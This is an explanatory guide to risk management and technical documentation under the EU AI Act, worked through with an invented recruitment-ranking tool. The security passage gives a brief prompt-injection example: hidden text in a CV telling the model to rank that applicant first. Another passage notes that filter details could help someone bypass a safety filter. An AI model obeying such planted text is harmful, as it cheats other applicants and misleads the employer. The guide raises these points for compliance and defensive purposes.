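# Risk management under the EU AI Act: documenting safety while protecting trade secrets

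## Who must do what under the AI Act, and from when

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties begin in stages. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists 2 August 2028 as the last main stage. The Act bans a few practices and sets transparency rules for others. If an AI product could do serious harm, the company behind it must look for ways that harm could occur, reduce the risk, record this work and show the record to an authority. These duties apply to any company that puts AI on the EU market, wherever it is headquartered.

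*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It is best known for giving companies more time to comply, but it also moved some supervision from national authorities to the EU level.

### Rules for systems and rules for models

Two sets of rules matter here. The rules for high-risk systems are modelled on EU product-safety law, under which a manufacturer must show that a lift or a medical device meets the legal requirements before selling it. The rules for general-purpose models cover large models that can do many kinds of tasks and are built into products such as chatbots.

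A system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III of the Act lists the uses, including recruitment and remote biometric identification. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on toys, lifts and medical devices. An AI system falls under Annex I when it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and the law requires a third-party assessment of the product. The Omnibus narrowed this category. Under the new Article 6(1a) and (1b), which the non-profit Future of Life Institute reproduces in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a system that serves only convenience or efficiency is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. For some Annex I products, including cars, trains and now machinery, the Act's requirements apply through the sector's own legislation rather than directly.

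A provider whose system has a use listed in Annex III can avoid the high-risk classification if it concludes that the system poses no significant risk of harm. It must document that assessment before the system goes on the market and register the system in an EU database. A national authority can ask to see the assessment.

A general-purpose model has no single use, so its provider cannot assess the risks use by use, as the maker of a recruitment tool can. The Act therefore gives these providers two documentation duties. EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's agency for safety at work, lists the relevant annexes: Annex XI for the model's technical documentation, and Annex XII for the information given to companies that build the model into their own systems. Article 53(2) exempts providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence from both duties, unless it is a model with systemic risk.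 Such models have high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 floating point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Their providers must also notify the Commission, then assess and reduce the systemic risks. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, most of the providers concerned have signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary code of July 2025 that sets out how to do this.

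One company can fall under both sets of rules. If it trains a general-purpose model and also sells a recruitment tool built on that model, it must prepare separate documentation for the model and the tool.

### The actors, and who reads what

Article 3 defines providers and deployers, and *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, is a marked-up copy of the definitions. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has someone develop it, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than private purposes. If a software company makes a tool for ranking job applications and a bank uses it to screen applicants, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

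The provider writes nearly all the documents. For a high-risk system, the main one is the technical documentation, which shows compliance. Under Article 11, its intended readers are national authorities and notified bodies, who must be able to assess the system from it. The bank in the example instead receives the instructions for use, a separate document that explains what the tool is for and how to use it properly.

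A notified body is an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess whether certain high-risk systems comply. It reads the file before the product goes on sale. Among Annex III systems, only biometric ones currently involve a notified body, according to recital 43 of the Omnibus. The software house therefore checks its own compliance, and the first outsider to open its file may be an official, possibly years after the first sale. For Annex I products, the route depends on the product law. Where that law lets a manufacturer skip the outside assessment by following harmonised standards (technical standards that European bodies write at the Commission's request), the manufacturer may still do so if it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

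The official who reads the file usually works for a market surveillance authority, the national authority that checks products already on the market. A public body that enforces fundamental rights law, such as the law against discrimination, can also obtain documents from the file through the market surveillance authority when its work requires them.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models and some of the systems built on them. The Omnibus widened its role in supervising those systems. The Office now has sole charge of a system when the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both the system and the model underneath, with exceptions that include Annex I products and critical infrastructure. For example, if the maker of a general-purpose model sells a recruitment tool based on it, the AI Office supervises the tool, whereas a national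 authority supervises a similar tool that an unrelated company builds on the same model. The Office also has sole charge of AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine.

### The timetable

High-risk duties were originally due to begin on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for Annex I products. According to recitals 2 and 40 of the Omnibus, the legislators moved these dates because official guidance and the technical standards that providers need to comply were late, and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. Keeping the old dates would have raised costs by more than the legislators thought justified.

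The European Commission's 2025 proposal would have linked the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support, but Parliament and the Council settled on fixed dates. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records its vote of 16 June. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July, six days before the Annex III duties would have begun.

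| What begins | Date | Original date, if changed |
|---|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2025 | |
| Authorities' duty of confidentiality (Article 78) | 2 August 2025 | |
| Commission enforcement against model providers | 2 August 2026 | |
| Compliance deadline for models on the market before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | |
| Duties for Annex III high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2026 |
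| Duties for Annex I high-risk systems | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2027 |

The new dates apply whether or not the standards are ready, so providers know when they must comply but are less certain how. Recital 40 makes the Commission responsible for timely support, but some of that support is due late. For example, the technical documentation must include a plan for monitoring the system after sale, and the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish its guidance on that plan. A provider of an Annex III system that waits for this guidance could have three months to apply it.

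A provider that lawfully places at least one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date may keep selling units of the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. The full set of duties then applies, including the conformity assessment (the check that the system meets the requirements). The rule suits hardware better than software, because a company that retrains its recruitment tool every few months will have to judge each time whether the change is significant. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Until then, a provider may have no file on an older system to show an official, because the law did not require one.

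Providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. During that year, the AI Office received information from providers of the most advanced models and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with them. It intends to keep trying dialogue first. Where that is not enough, the Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to demand information, ask for access to a model to evaluate it, require a provider to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover. It can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. As of December 2026, the largest model developers already have to consider what to show an authority, while most makers of high-risk systems still have a year or more to prepare.

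The confidentiality rule, Article 78, has applied since 2 August 2025, though secondary accounts differ on the date. Point (b) of Future of Life Institute's *Article 113*, the Act's article on dates in its amended form, lists Article 78 among the provisions that apply from that day, and the Omnibus did not change that point. Most of the Act's other supervision rules have applied only since its general date, 2 August 2026. Authorities' duty of confidentiality therefore began on the same day as model providers' obligations, and it already covered what companies told the AI Office during the first year of dialogues.

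### Disclosure to authorities, customers and the public

Suppose the provider of a general-purpose model runs a filter that blocks requests for help with building a weapon. In a report to the AI Office, the provider explains which signals the filter looks for, what examples its engineers trained it on, where they set the threshold for blocking, and how often testers got past it. An official needs this detail to judge whether the filter works. But an engineer at a rival company could use the same pages to build the same filter without months of trial and error. Someone trying to defeat the filter would also find them useful, so there is reason to keep them secret even if no competitor is interested.

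The Omnibus contains a similar case. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that can foreseeably generate intimate images of real people without their consent, unless the provider has reasonable and adequate safeguards. Recital 12 mentions content filters and refusal training (teaching a model to turn down certain requests) as possible safeguards. They count as adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images. A provider probably could not demonstrate that without describing the safeguard and the tests behind it.

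The provider's risk in describing it depends on who receives the description. An authority, or a notified body working on an assessment, can ask for the most information. It may even see the source code of a high-risk system. Under Article 74(13), as Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, a market surveillance authority must give reasons, must need the code to assess compliance, and must first have exhausted testing and documents or found them insufficient. Article 78, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, requires the Commission, market surveillance authorities, notified bodies and others involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets and source code.

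A business customer has a narrower claim to information, limited to what it needs to meet its own duties. The bank needs to know how to use the recruitment tool properly, and a company that builds a product on someone else's model needs to understand the model well enough to comply. A customer is entitled to more if it turns another company's system into a high-risk one and so becomes its provider. Under Article 25, the original provider must then give it sufficient technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access, including for testing. This duty doesn't apply if the original provider clearly specified beforehand that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. Customers may also be or become competitors, and Article 78's confidentiality rules address those who apply the Act, not those who buy the product. A provider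 should therefore have a confidentiality agreement in place before it sends documents to a customer.

The public receives the least information, mainly through the EU database and the decisions the AI Office publishes when it finds a breach or accepts binding commitments. In the filter example, a provider might tell the public that the filter blocks requests about weapons, tell a customer which harmless requests it tends to block by mistake, and give the AI Office the threshold and the test results. Publication is also the hardest disclosure to undo. A trade secret is, roughly, information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to protect, so a company that publishes how its filter works can no longer claim that information as a trade secret.

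## Running the risk management process for a high-risk system

Under Article 9 of the Act, the provider of a high-risk system must establish, implement, document and maintain a risk management system. The Act does not define these verbs. According to legal commentary on the draft Act, they mean that the responsible managers have approved written procedures, staff understand and follow them, and the company reviews them regularly and can show them to an authority on request.

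The European Commission's *Article 9*, the official text as amended to July 2026, requires a "continuous iterative process" throughout the system's life. The provider identifies and estimates risks, adopts measures to reduce them, and then assesses the remaining risk. If too much remains, the provider repeats these steps. If no measure can reduce the risk enough, the provider cannot lawfully sell the system. The Act does not fix the number of rounds, but one during development and one before release is probably the minimum that fits the wording.

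The example is again the software company whose tool ranks job applications. Its customers use the tool on 40,000 applications a year. The company and all figures about the tool are invented.

### Finding and estimating the risks

The first step is to identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when customers use the system for its intended purpose. Engineers usually begin with hazards, meaning potential sources of harm. CEN-CENELEC's draft European standard, *AI Risk Management* (2026), separates a hazard from the scenario it sets off, the resulting hazardous situation and the harm. In the hiring tool, the hazard might be training data from past hires, few of whom had career breaks. The tool learns to mark down gaps in employment. An applicant who took parental leave then lands near the bottom of the list, where no recruiter looks,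 and loses the chance of a job for a reason closely linked to sex. Writing out every step helps because the company can intervene at any of them to prevent the harm.

The Act does not define a "known" risk. Commentary on the draft suggested that the term should include anything a provider could find out with reasonable effort, such as an entry in a public incident database, so that providers don't benefit from not looking. For foreseeable risks, it proposed a rule of thumb that the greater the potential harm, the harder a provider must try to foresee it. The final text narrowed the draft's "foreseeable" to "reasonably foreseeable", but the rule still works because how much searching is reasonable depends on the potential harm.

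Next the provider estimates each risk by judging how likely the harm is and how severe it would be, and evaluates whether the risk is acceptable. At this step it must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which means use outside the intended purpose that ordinary human behaviour can lead to. CEN-CENELEC add in a note that such misuse can be unintentional. Suppose the company sells its tool as an aid for recruiters who read every application. It should expect that a recruiter with 600 applications and two days may reject the bottom half of the list without reading it.

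Article 9 mentions misuse at the estimation step but limits the identification step to the intended purpose. A company cannot estimate a risk it has not identified, so in practice it has to look for misuse from the start, and the draft standard puts misuse under identification.

The third step is to evaluate other risks found through post-market monitoring, the provider's tracking of the system after sale. These can include risks from uses that nobody could have foreseen. For example, once the data show that customers are using the tool to choose whom to make redundant, the company must then evaluate the risks of that use.

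Article 9(3) limits the risk management process to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through the system's design or development, or by giving adequate technical information. If an employer decides to hire nobody over 50 and deletes their applications by hand, the provider of the hiring tool cannot reduce that risk in any of these ways. The process should still cover the risk that recruiters trust the tool's ranking too much, even if the provider argues that this is the customer's problem. The provider can change how the screen presents the ranking or warn customers about cut-offs, and the test under Article 9(3) is whether the provider can reduce the risk, whoever causes it.

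### Choosing measures and testing them

Article 9(5) requires the provider first to eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, "in as far as technically feasible". The provider must then add controls, where appropriate, for risks it cannot eliminate. It must also give deployers the information they need and, where appropriate, training. Product-safety engineers have long used much the same order, because a safer design protects people however the user behaves, while a warning works only if somebody reads it in time to act on it.

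For the hiring tool, the design measure is to retrain the model so that it stops penalising career breaks. As a control, human reviewers at the customer read low-ranked applications and restore those that the tool wrongly ranked low. For information, the instructions explain why customers should not reject everyone below a cut-off. The provider must take into account the knowledge and training it can expect of its customers. A large bank may have a specialist who understands error rates, but a small builder hiring two apprentices will not, so a technical warning would be of little use to the builder.

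Measures can also interfere with one another, and Article 9(4) requires the provider to consider how they interact. If the company removes employment dates from applications, the tool can no longer count gaps, but it also can't use the dates to assess experience, and reviewers lose information they might need to spot a bad ranking. The provider must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. For example, a tool that ranks apprenticeship applicants will rank some 16-year-olds.

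Companies that already run a risk management process under other EU law, such as banks and medical device manufacturers, can combine it with the one Article 9 requires.

Testing helps the provider choose risk management measures and check whether they work. The provider may test at any point in development but must test before the system goes on the market. It has to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's intended purpose. A metric is what the testers measure, such as the share of good applications that the tool ranks too low, and a threshold is the value the system has to meet. The threshold is probabilistic because testers see only a sample of cases and have to estimate how often the system will fail on the rest.

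The draft Act used "preliminarily defined" here, which some readers took to mean provisional. "Prior defined" leaves much less room for that reading. The company has to set its limit before it runs the test.

### The hiring tool in numbers

In its first test, the tool wrongly downgrades 2% of applications, putting them among those a busy recruiter is unlikely to open even though a panel of experienced recruiters would have shortlisted the applicants. At 40,000 applications a year, that comes to 800 people.

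The company decides that the error rate must be below 0.5% and writes down how it will check this. Testers will run the redesigned tool on 2,000 applications that were not used to train it and calculate a one-sided 95% upper bound on the error rate. That bound must be below 0.5%. The company then retrains the tool and runs the test, which finds four errors.

Four errors in 2,000 is a rate of 0.2%, but a worse tool could get the same result on a lucky sample. The upper bound accounts for this. It is the error rate at which a sample of 2,000 would show four or fewer errors only 5% of the time, which here is about 0.46%. The tool passes narrowly. A fifth error would have raised the bound to about 0.53%, and the tool would have failed.

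The company expects reviewers to catch three quarters of the remaining errors.

| Stage | Error rate | People wrongly downgraded per year |
|---|---|---|
| Before the redesign | 2% | 800 |
| After the redesign, best estimate | 0.2% | 80 |
| After the redesign, upper bound | about 0.46% | 183 |
| After human review, best estimate | 0.05% | 20 |
| After human review, upper bound | about 0.11% | 46 |

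The last two rows are less certain than they look. The upper bound accounts only for sampling error, and it assumes that next year's applicants resemble those in the test. The company also needs evidence that reviewers catch three quarters of the errors. It could get some by mixing applications that the tool had misjudged into the reviewers' normal work and counting how many they restore. If reviewers catch only half of the errors, the range is 40 to 91 people. If a customer's reviewers never open the low-ranked applications, the range returns to 80 to 183.

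Small companies may struggle with the size of the test. Even a tool that makes no errors needs about 600 test applications before the upper bound on its error rate drops below 0.5%.

### How monitoring and incidents restart the process

Under Article 72, the provider must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its lifetime. The effort should be proportionate to the technology and the risk. Customers hold much of this data and must themselves monitor the system and inform the provider, but the provider would be wise to agree with them in the contract what they will send and how often.

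Suppose that in the first three months, customers run 10,000 applications through the tool and their reviewers restore 60. If the reviewers catch three quarters of the errors, the tool made about 80, which is 0.8% and well above the limit. Perhaps a hospital has started using it to recruit nurses, whose careers differ from those in the training data. The company has to revisit its estimate, find the cause and decide whether to retrain the tool or tell customers not to use it for nurses.

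A low number of corrections is weak evidence that the tool works well, because reviewers may have stopped checking its rankings. Complaints are an even poorer guide, since rejected applicants rarely know how the tool ranked them. Good monitoring therefore includes having someone regularly read a random sample of low-ranked applications with care.

Some events trigger a formal report as well. A serious incident, in the Act's definition, is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

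- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for the disruption of critical infrastructure or for a widespread infringement, which is roughly a breach that harms people in several member states. The provider may send an incomplete report first and fill in the rest later.

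After reporting a serious incident, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action, which means repeating the Article 9 process from its first step. It must inform the authority before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Most software teams are used to fixing a fault and releasing a new version first. A company should at least keep an exact copy of the version that failed, with its settings and logs.

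For the hiring tool, the third item on the list matters most. A random error probably doesn't infringe an applicant's rights. But the definition of a serious incident sets no minimum number of victims, so the company may well have one if it finds that 30 applicants lost out because they had taken parental leave, even though its overall error rate is within the limit.

### Who may call the remaining risk acceptable

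Between 20 and 46 people a year would still miss a fair chance at a job. Article 9(5) requires that the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, be "judged to be acceptable", but that sentence doesn't specify who makes the judgment.

In practice, the provider is the first to decide which risks are acceptable, because Article 16 makes it responsible for meeting the requirements. The draft European standard makes management responsible for the policy on setting acceptability criteria, so the decision should not be left to the engineer who ran the test. No notified body checks a hiring tool before sale, so the company that profits from the tool decides how much harm to applicants is acceptable without their input.

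However, the provider's judgement is not final. A market surveillance authority can find that the provider has not met Article 9. Under Article 82, it can also require action on a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A court hearing a discrimination claim would have no reason to treat the provider's 0.5% limit as a defence.

Critics have objected since the draft stage that the Act contains no test for whether a risk is acceptable. Commentary on the draft pointed out that providers had no guidance and could not take a standard from AI ethics, where nobody has settled how fair a system must be. It suggested defining acceptable risk as product safety does, as the level of risk that people accept in a given context based on the current values of society. On this view, a provider has to weigh risks against benefits and cannot simply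 apply its own appetite for risk. The definition rules out some bad answers but doesn't give providers a numerical threshold.

One argument for letting providers judge acceptable risk is that no legislator could set a single limit for lifts, heart monitors and recruitment software, and that EU product law has long left such judgements to manufacturers under supervision. A provider can also compare its system with what people do without it. If, hypothetically, recruiters working alone wrongly reject 3% of good applicants, a tool with an error rate of 0.2% looks like a clear improvement. But the comparison is weaker when many employers use the same tool, because it can make the same mistake about the same person every time. Different recruiters make different mistakes, so a person one employer overlooks may do well with the next.

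Article 9(5) also leaves unclear when a provider may stop reducing risk. If another three months of work would bring the error rate down to 0.1%, can the company still release the tool at 0.2%? On a strict reading it cannot, because it must reduce risks as far as technically feasible, even after meeting its own limit. A softer reading relies on Article 8, under which providers meet the requirements in light of the generally acknowledged state of the art. CEN-CENELEC define that as what is currently and generally accepted as good practice, which need not include experimental research. The softer reading seems more workable, since almost any software could improve with more time. But a provider that relies on it should record which further improvements it considered and why it didn't make them.

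Harms to fundamental rights are harder to assess. A risk score combines probability with severity, and it is hard to put a severity on losing an interview because of one's age. An average error rate can also hide the differences between groups that discrimination law is concerned with. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 test applications came from people over 55, and all four errors were in that group. The overall rate is still 0.2%, so the tool passes, but the rate for older applicants is 2%, no better than the tool's average before the redesign. If the same pattern holds in use, all of the roughly 80 errors a year before human review will be among about 4,000 older applicants.

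Scoring is still useful where rights are concerned, because the problem in this example only became visible when somebody counted errors by age. A provider can use numbers to find out how often a harm occurs and to whom, but should use legal reasoning to decide whether it is permissible at all. The law allows some interferences with rights, for instance with privacy, if they serve a legitimate aim and are proportionate, but it doesn't allow a company to offset unlawful discrimination against one group with better results for everyone else. A provider can build this into its criteria by setting a separate limit for each group and by treating unlawful discrimination as a bar to release.

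Separate limits need much more data. With 200 older applicants in the test, even a test with no errors would show only that their error rate is below about 1.5%. To test against a limit of 0.5%, the company would need about 600 older applicants. The draft standard has an annex on fundamental rights, with sections on how protection varies and on setting criteria for interferences with rights. The annex is informative, so it offers guidance but sets no requirements.

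### What the European standards settle

Harmonised standards, which the European bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing jointly, should make some of this easier. Providers don't have to use them, but a system developed in line with one enjoys a presumption of conformity once the Official Journal has published the standard's reference, as the Commission's research centre, the JRC, explained in 2024. An authority must then start by assuming that the system meets the requirements the standard covers, though it can still show otherwise. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, each of these standards will come with an annex that maps its clauses to the legal requirements. A provider should read that annex first, because the presumption applies only to the requirements the standard covers.

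The first of these standards, EN 18286, is finished. It covers quality management, meaning the company-wide procedures a provider uses to make sure it meets the Act. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and the publication of its reference to 14 October. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) links it especially to Article 17, on quality management. Article 17 requires a provider's procedures to include the risk management system, but a company that follows EN 18286 should not assume that it gains a presumption of conformity with Article 9 as well. The company must still show that its hiring tool is safe enough.

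The standard on risk management, prEN 18228, is still a draft, as the "pr" in its name indicates. It went out to the national standards bodies for comment on 7 May 2026, and iTeh's *AI Risk Management*, a standards seller's catalogue entry, gives 30 March 2027 as the planned publication date. Germany's comment period ran from 11 September to 11 November 2026, according to *AI Risk Management* (2026), a listing by DIN, the German standards institute. If the standard appears on time and its reference follows as quickly as EN 18286's did, providers of Annex III systems will have it about five months before their duties begin in December 2027. They would do well to start from the draft now, even though it may change and gives no legal protection.

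The draft standard, prEN 18228, may change less than the commenters hope. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the two bodies' decision in October 2025 to speed up their work on AI. When national bodies approve a draft at the comment stage, the usual final vote can be skipped, and the committee deals with their comments in the next version. If prEN 18228 takes this route, the first edition could contain faults that people have already pointed out.

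The draft requires providers to establish objective criteria but "does not specify acceptable risk levels", so it would not settle the dispute about acceptability. It has clauses on how to set criteria for individual risks and for the overall residual risk, and an annex on the objective evidence behind them. Following it would help the hiring company defend how it arrived at 0.5%, but the company would still have to choose the figure itself.

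Even so, the people who write the standard have influence, because they decide what counts as a proper process and sufficient evidence. According to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), a complainant raised this with the Commission, asking about the transparency rules for the two bodies and the range of experts on the committee responsible, and on 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness. DIN also charges at least €173.40 for the draft, which is little for a software company but may well deter a rejected applicant who wants to know what the company should have done.

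Many companies already follow ISO standards such as ISO 31000 on risk management, ISO/IEC 23894 on AI risk or ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management systems. These are useful preparation, but following them creates no presumption of conformity under the Act. ISO 31000 deals with risks to an organisation's objectives, so a register based on it might list a lawsuit over the hiring tool, a fine or a lost customer. Article 9 covers risks to the applicant. The draft standard prEN 18228 expressly excludes risks faced by organisations from its scope, and it takes its definition of the risk management file from ISO 14971, the standard for medical devices. A provider that relies on its ISO 31000 register may therefore document the risks to itself thoroughly but omit the risks to the 800 applicants its tool rejected.

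### How the process fails and what gives it away

The easiest way to defeat Article 9 is to choose the threshold after seeing the results. A company that finds four errors in 2,000 can announce a limit of 0.5% and pass, even if it would have chosen 0.3% beforehand. The finished report looks the same either way. But under the draft standard, the test plan is a written document in the risk management file, so a reviewer can compare the plan's version history with the time of the first test run. If the limit appears only in the final report, or changed on the day of the test, the company should have to explain why.

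Repeated testing is harder to spot. A tool whose true error rate is exactly 0.5% has about a 3% chance of passing the test in the example. If the company draws ten fresh samples and reports the best one, the chance rises to about a quarter. A reviewer should therefore ask for the log of every run, including the failures, and check that the number of runs matches the plan. Retesting after a real change to the system is legitimate, but the record should show what changed.

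Risk management can also fail when a company defines its product's intended purpose too narrowly. Stating in the instructions that recruiters must read every application, for instance, can shorten the list of risks. But the Act's definition of intended purpose also covers promotional and sales materials. If the company promises in a brochure to cut reading time by 90%, it is advertising a use that its risk assessment leaves out.

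Some companies will also rely on the cheapest measure, a sentence in the instructions. If the file lists this for most hazards, the provider has probably not considered what a better design could do. A similar sign is a control with a suspiciously round success rate and no test to support it, such as a guess that reviewers catch three quarters of all errors. The person reviewing the file can ask who measured the rate, at which customer and on how many applications.

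The most common failure may be that the process stops at release. A company does careful work before the sale, files it, and moves its engineers to the next product. Two years later, its system has had a dozen updates and customers have sent in hundreds of corrections, but the latest entry in the risk management file dates from the week before launch.

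## Writing and keeping the technical documentation

The file on the hiring tool has to make sense without the engineers who built the tool, because they may have left the company by the time an official opens it. Under Article 11, the provider must draw up this technical documentation before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date. The European Commission's *Article 11*, the official text with the Omnibus changes, requires the information "in a clear and comprehensive form". Annex IV lists the minimum contents, which the Commission can amend as technology changes. For a product such as a lift or a medical device, the provider writes one file that covers both the AI Act and the product law.

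There is no official guidance yet on how much detail is enough. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) deal only with whether a system is high-risk, and leave the requirements to later guidelines. The wording of Annex IV helps a little, since it requires only a "basic" description of the user interface but a "detailed" one of the development process, the risk management system and the monitoring after sale. A reasonable test is whether a competent outsider who has never spoken to the developers could judge from the file whether the system meets each requirement, and check the evidence.

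### What Annex IV requires

*Annex IV* begins with a general description of the system, including its intended purpose, its version, the forms in which the provider sells it, the hardware and software it works with, and the instructions for use. An assessor needs this description to confirm that the file matches the product on sale. It can be short, but it must be exact. "Version 3.2, sold as a module for personnel software" is exact enough, but "our recruitment platform" could refer to more than one product or version.

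The provider next describes its development methods, including any pre-trained model from another company. If the hiring tool is built on another company's language model, the provider has to name that model and explain how it adapted the model, because the tool may have inherited faults that the provider never thought to test for. The supplier may be the only one who knows about these faults. Article 25(4), as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires the two companies to agree in writing on what information and technical access the supplier will give.

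An assessor is most likely to find the cause of a risk in the design choices. The provider must describe the system's general logic, what it optimises for, the main choices with their reasons and assumptions, and any trade-offs made to meet the Act's requirements. An assessor who reads that the hiring tool learned from past hires can already suspect the problem with career breaks. If the company later switched to predicting the judgement of experienced recruiters, it should explain why and list the alternatives it rejected. A page for each major choice is often enough.

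To document the architecture, the provider explains how the software components feed into one another. A diagram with a paragraph on each component is usually enough. The assessor uses this description to trace where an error could enter and whether a later step would catch it. For example, if the component that reads CVs drops dates in an unfamiliar format, retraining the ranking model will not fix the error.

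The provider must also state the computing resources it used to develop, train, test and validate the system. This figure provides a rough check on the rest of the account, and it matters more when a company has modified a general-purpose model. The European Commission treats a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute as a sign that the company has become the provider of the modified model, which brings separate duties.

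Annex IV requires, where relevant, datasheets that describe the data and how the provider used them in training. An assessor needs to judge whether the data resemble the people the system will affect. For the hiring tool, the datasheet might record that the company used 300,000 applications from 12 employers, how many came from each age group, what instructions the labellers followed and how often they disagreed. The file should not include the applications themselves. The datasheet should also describe how the company cleaned the data, since a rule that deletes incomplete applications may remove people with unusual careers.

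Test reports and logs must be "dated and signed by the responsible persons". The date shows whether the provider set the limit before running the test, and the signature identifies someone who can answer questions. The report needs enough numbers for a reader to repeat the calculation, including results for the groups that the system might disadvantage. The provider also has to explain why its metrics suit the system. Overall accuracy would be a poor choice for the hiring tool, because if only one applicant in a hundred is suitable, a tool that rejects everybody is 99% accurate.

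On security, Annex IV lists only "cybersecurity measures put in place", but Article 15 lists threats such as tampering with training data and inputs designed to cause a mistake. For example, an applicant might hide text in a CV that instructs the model to rank it first. The assessor needs to know which attacks the provider considered, what it did about each and how it tested the defence, but rarely needs the exact rules of a filter.

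The technical documentation must include a "detailed description" of the Article 9 process. The file should contain the risk entries, the criteria for acceptable risk and the decisions, or refer to the exact version of the document that holds them, because a description of the procedure alone, which a company could think is enough, cannot show that the hiring tool is safe enough. The monitoring plan should state which data the company will collect, from whom and how often, and which result will make it reopen the assessment, so that an assessor can later check whether the company followed the plan.

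The rest of the file covers human oversight, the system's known limits, changes over its lifetime, the EU declaration of conformity and the harmonised standards the provider applied. A provider that applied no harmonised standards must instead describe in detail how it met the requirements. A provider that writes its file before the standard on risk management is ready will have to include such a description for Article 9.

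### One risk entry, written twice

A first draft of an entry for the hiring tool might read as follows:

> Risk: algorithmic bias. Likelihood: low. Severity: medium. Measures: more diverse training data, human oversight. Residual risk: acceptable.

An assessor can neither confirm nor refute this. The entry omits who might suffer which harm and how the company arrived at "low", and it would fit almost any AI product. A sufficient entry for the same risk could look like this, again with invented figures:

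| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazard and harm | Few people in the training data had career breaks, and the model learned to mark down gaps. An applicant returning from parental leave ranks so low that no recruiter opens the application. |
| People affected | About 5,000 of 40,000 applications a year show a break of six months or more. Most of these applicants are women, so the harm may be indirect sex discrimination. |
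| Risk before measures | Version 3.0 wrongly downgraded 60 of 500 test applications with a break (12%), which means about 600 people a year. |
| Measures | We removed the length of gaps from the model's inputs and retrained it. Customers' reviewers read low-ranked applications. The instructions warn against rejecting everyone below a cut-off. |
| Remaining weakness | The model could still infer a gap from employment dates. The test below would detect this. |
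| Limit, set 3 March 2026 | The one-sided 95% upper bound on the error rate for applicants with a break must be below 0.5%. |
| Test of version 3.2, 20 April 2026 | No errors in 620 new applications with a break, so the upper bound is about 0.48%. Report T-14, signed by the head of testing. |
| Test of human review | Reviewers at two customers restored 90 of 120 misjudged applications that we had mixed into their normal work (75%). |
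| Residual risk | Up to about 24 people a year before human review and 6 after it. |
| Decision | Acceptable, for the reasons in the minutes of 28 April 2026, signed by the managing director. We will reopen the entry if reviewers restore more than five applications with a break in any quarter. |

With this version, an assessor can repeat the arithmetic, ask for report T-14 and check whether the version number matches that of the product on sale. The assessor can also challenge the 75%, which rests on only two customers, and the six-month definition, which leaves out shorter breaks.

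The entry contains no code, no model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and no list of the model's other inputs. Annex IV does not list source code, but it does require the general logic of the algorithms and the reasons for the main choices, which a company can explain in ordinary sentences. A competitor reading the entry would learn that the company had removed gap lengths, which any specialist might have guessed.

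### The procedures behind the file

The technical documentation covers one AI system, while the quality management system under Article 17 covers how the company works, in written policies, procedures and instructions. Osborne Clarke's copy of the article lists 13 aspects of the quality management system, including design control, testing, data management, record-keeping, incident reporting and a framework for the responsibilities of management and staff.

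An assessor reads the technical file alongside the testing procedure. The file may contain a signed test report for version 3.2, while the procedure specifies who may sign, how often the company must test and what happens after a failure. If the procedure requires a test before every release, and the company has made twelve releases but has only three reports, the assessor can spot the problem without any knowledge of machine learning.

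The quality management system should be proportionate to the provider's size, but even a small provider must reach the level of protection the Act requires. Banks and other financial institutions can largely rely on the internal governance rules they already follow, but they must still meet the Act's requirements for risk management, post-market monitoring and serious incidents.

### Keeping documents and logs

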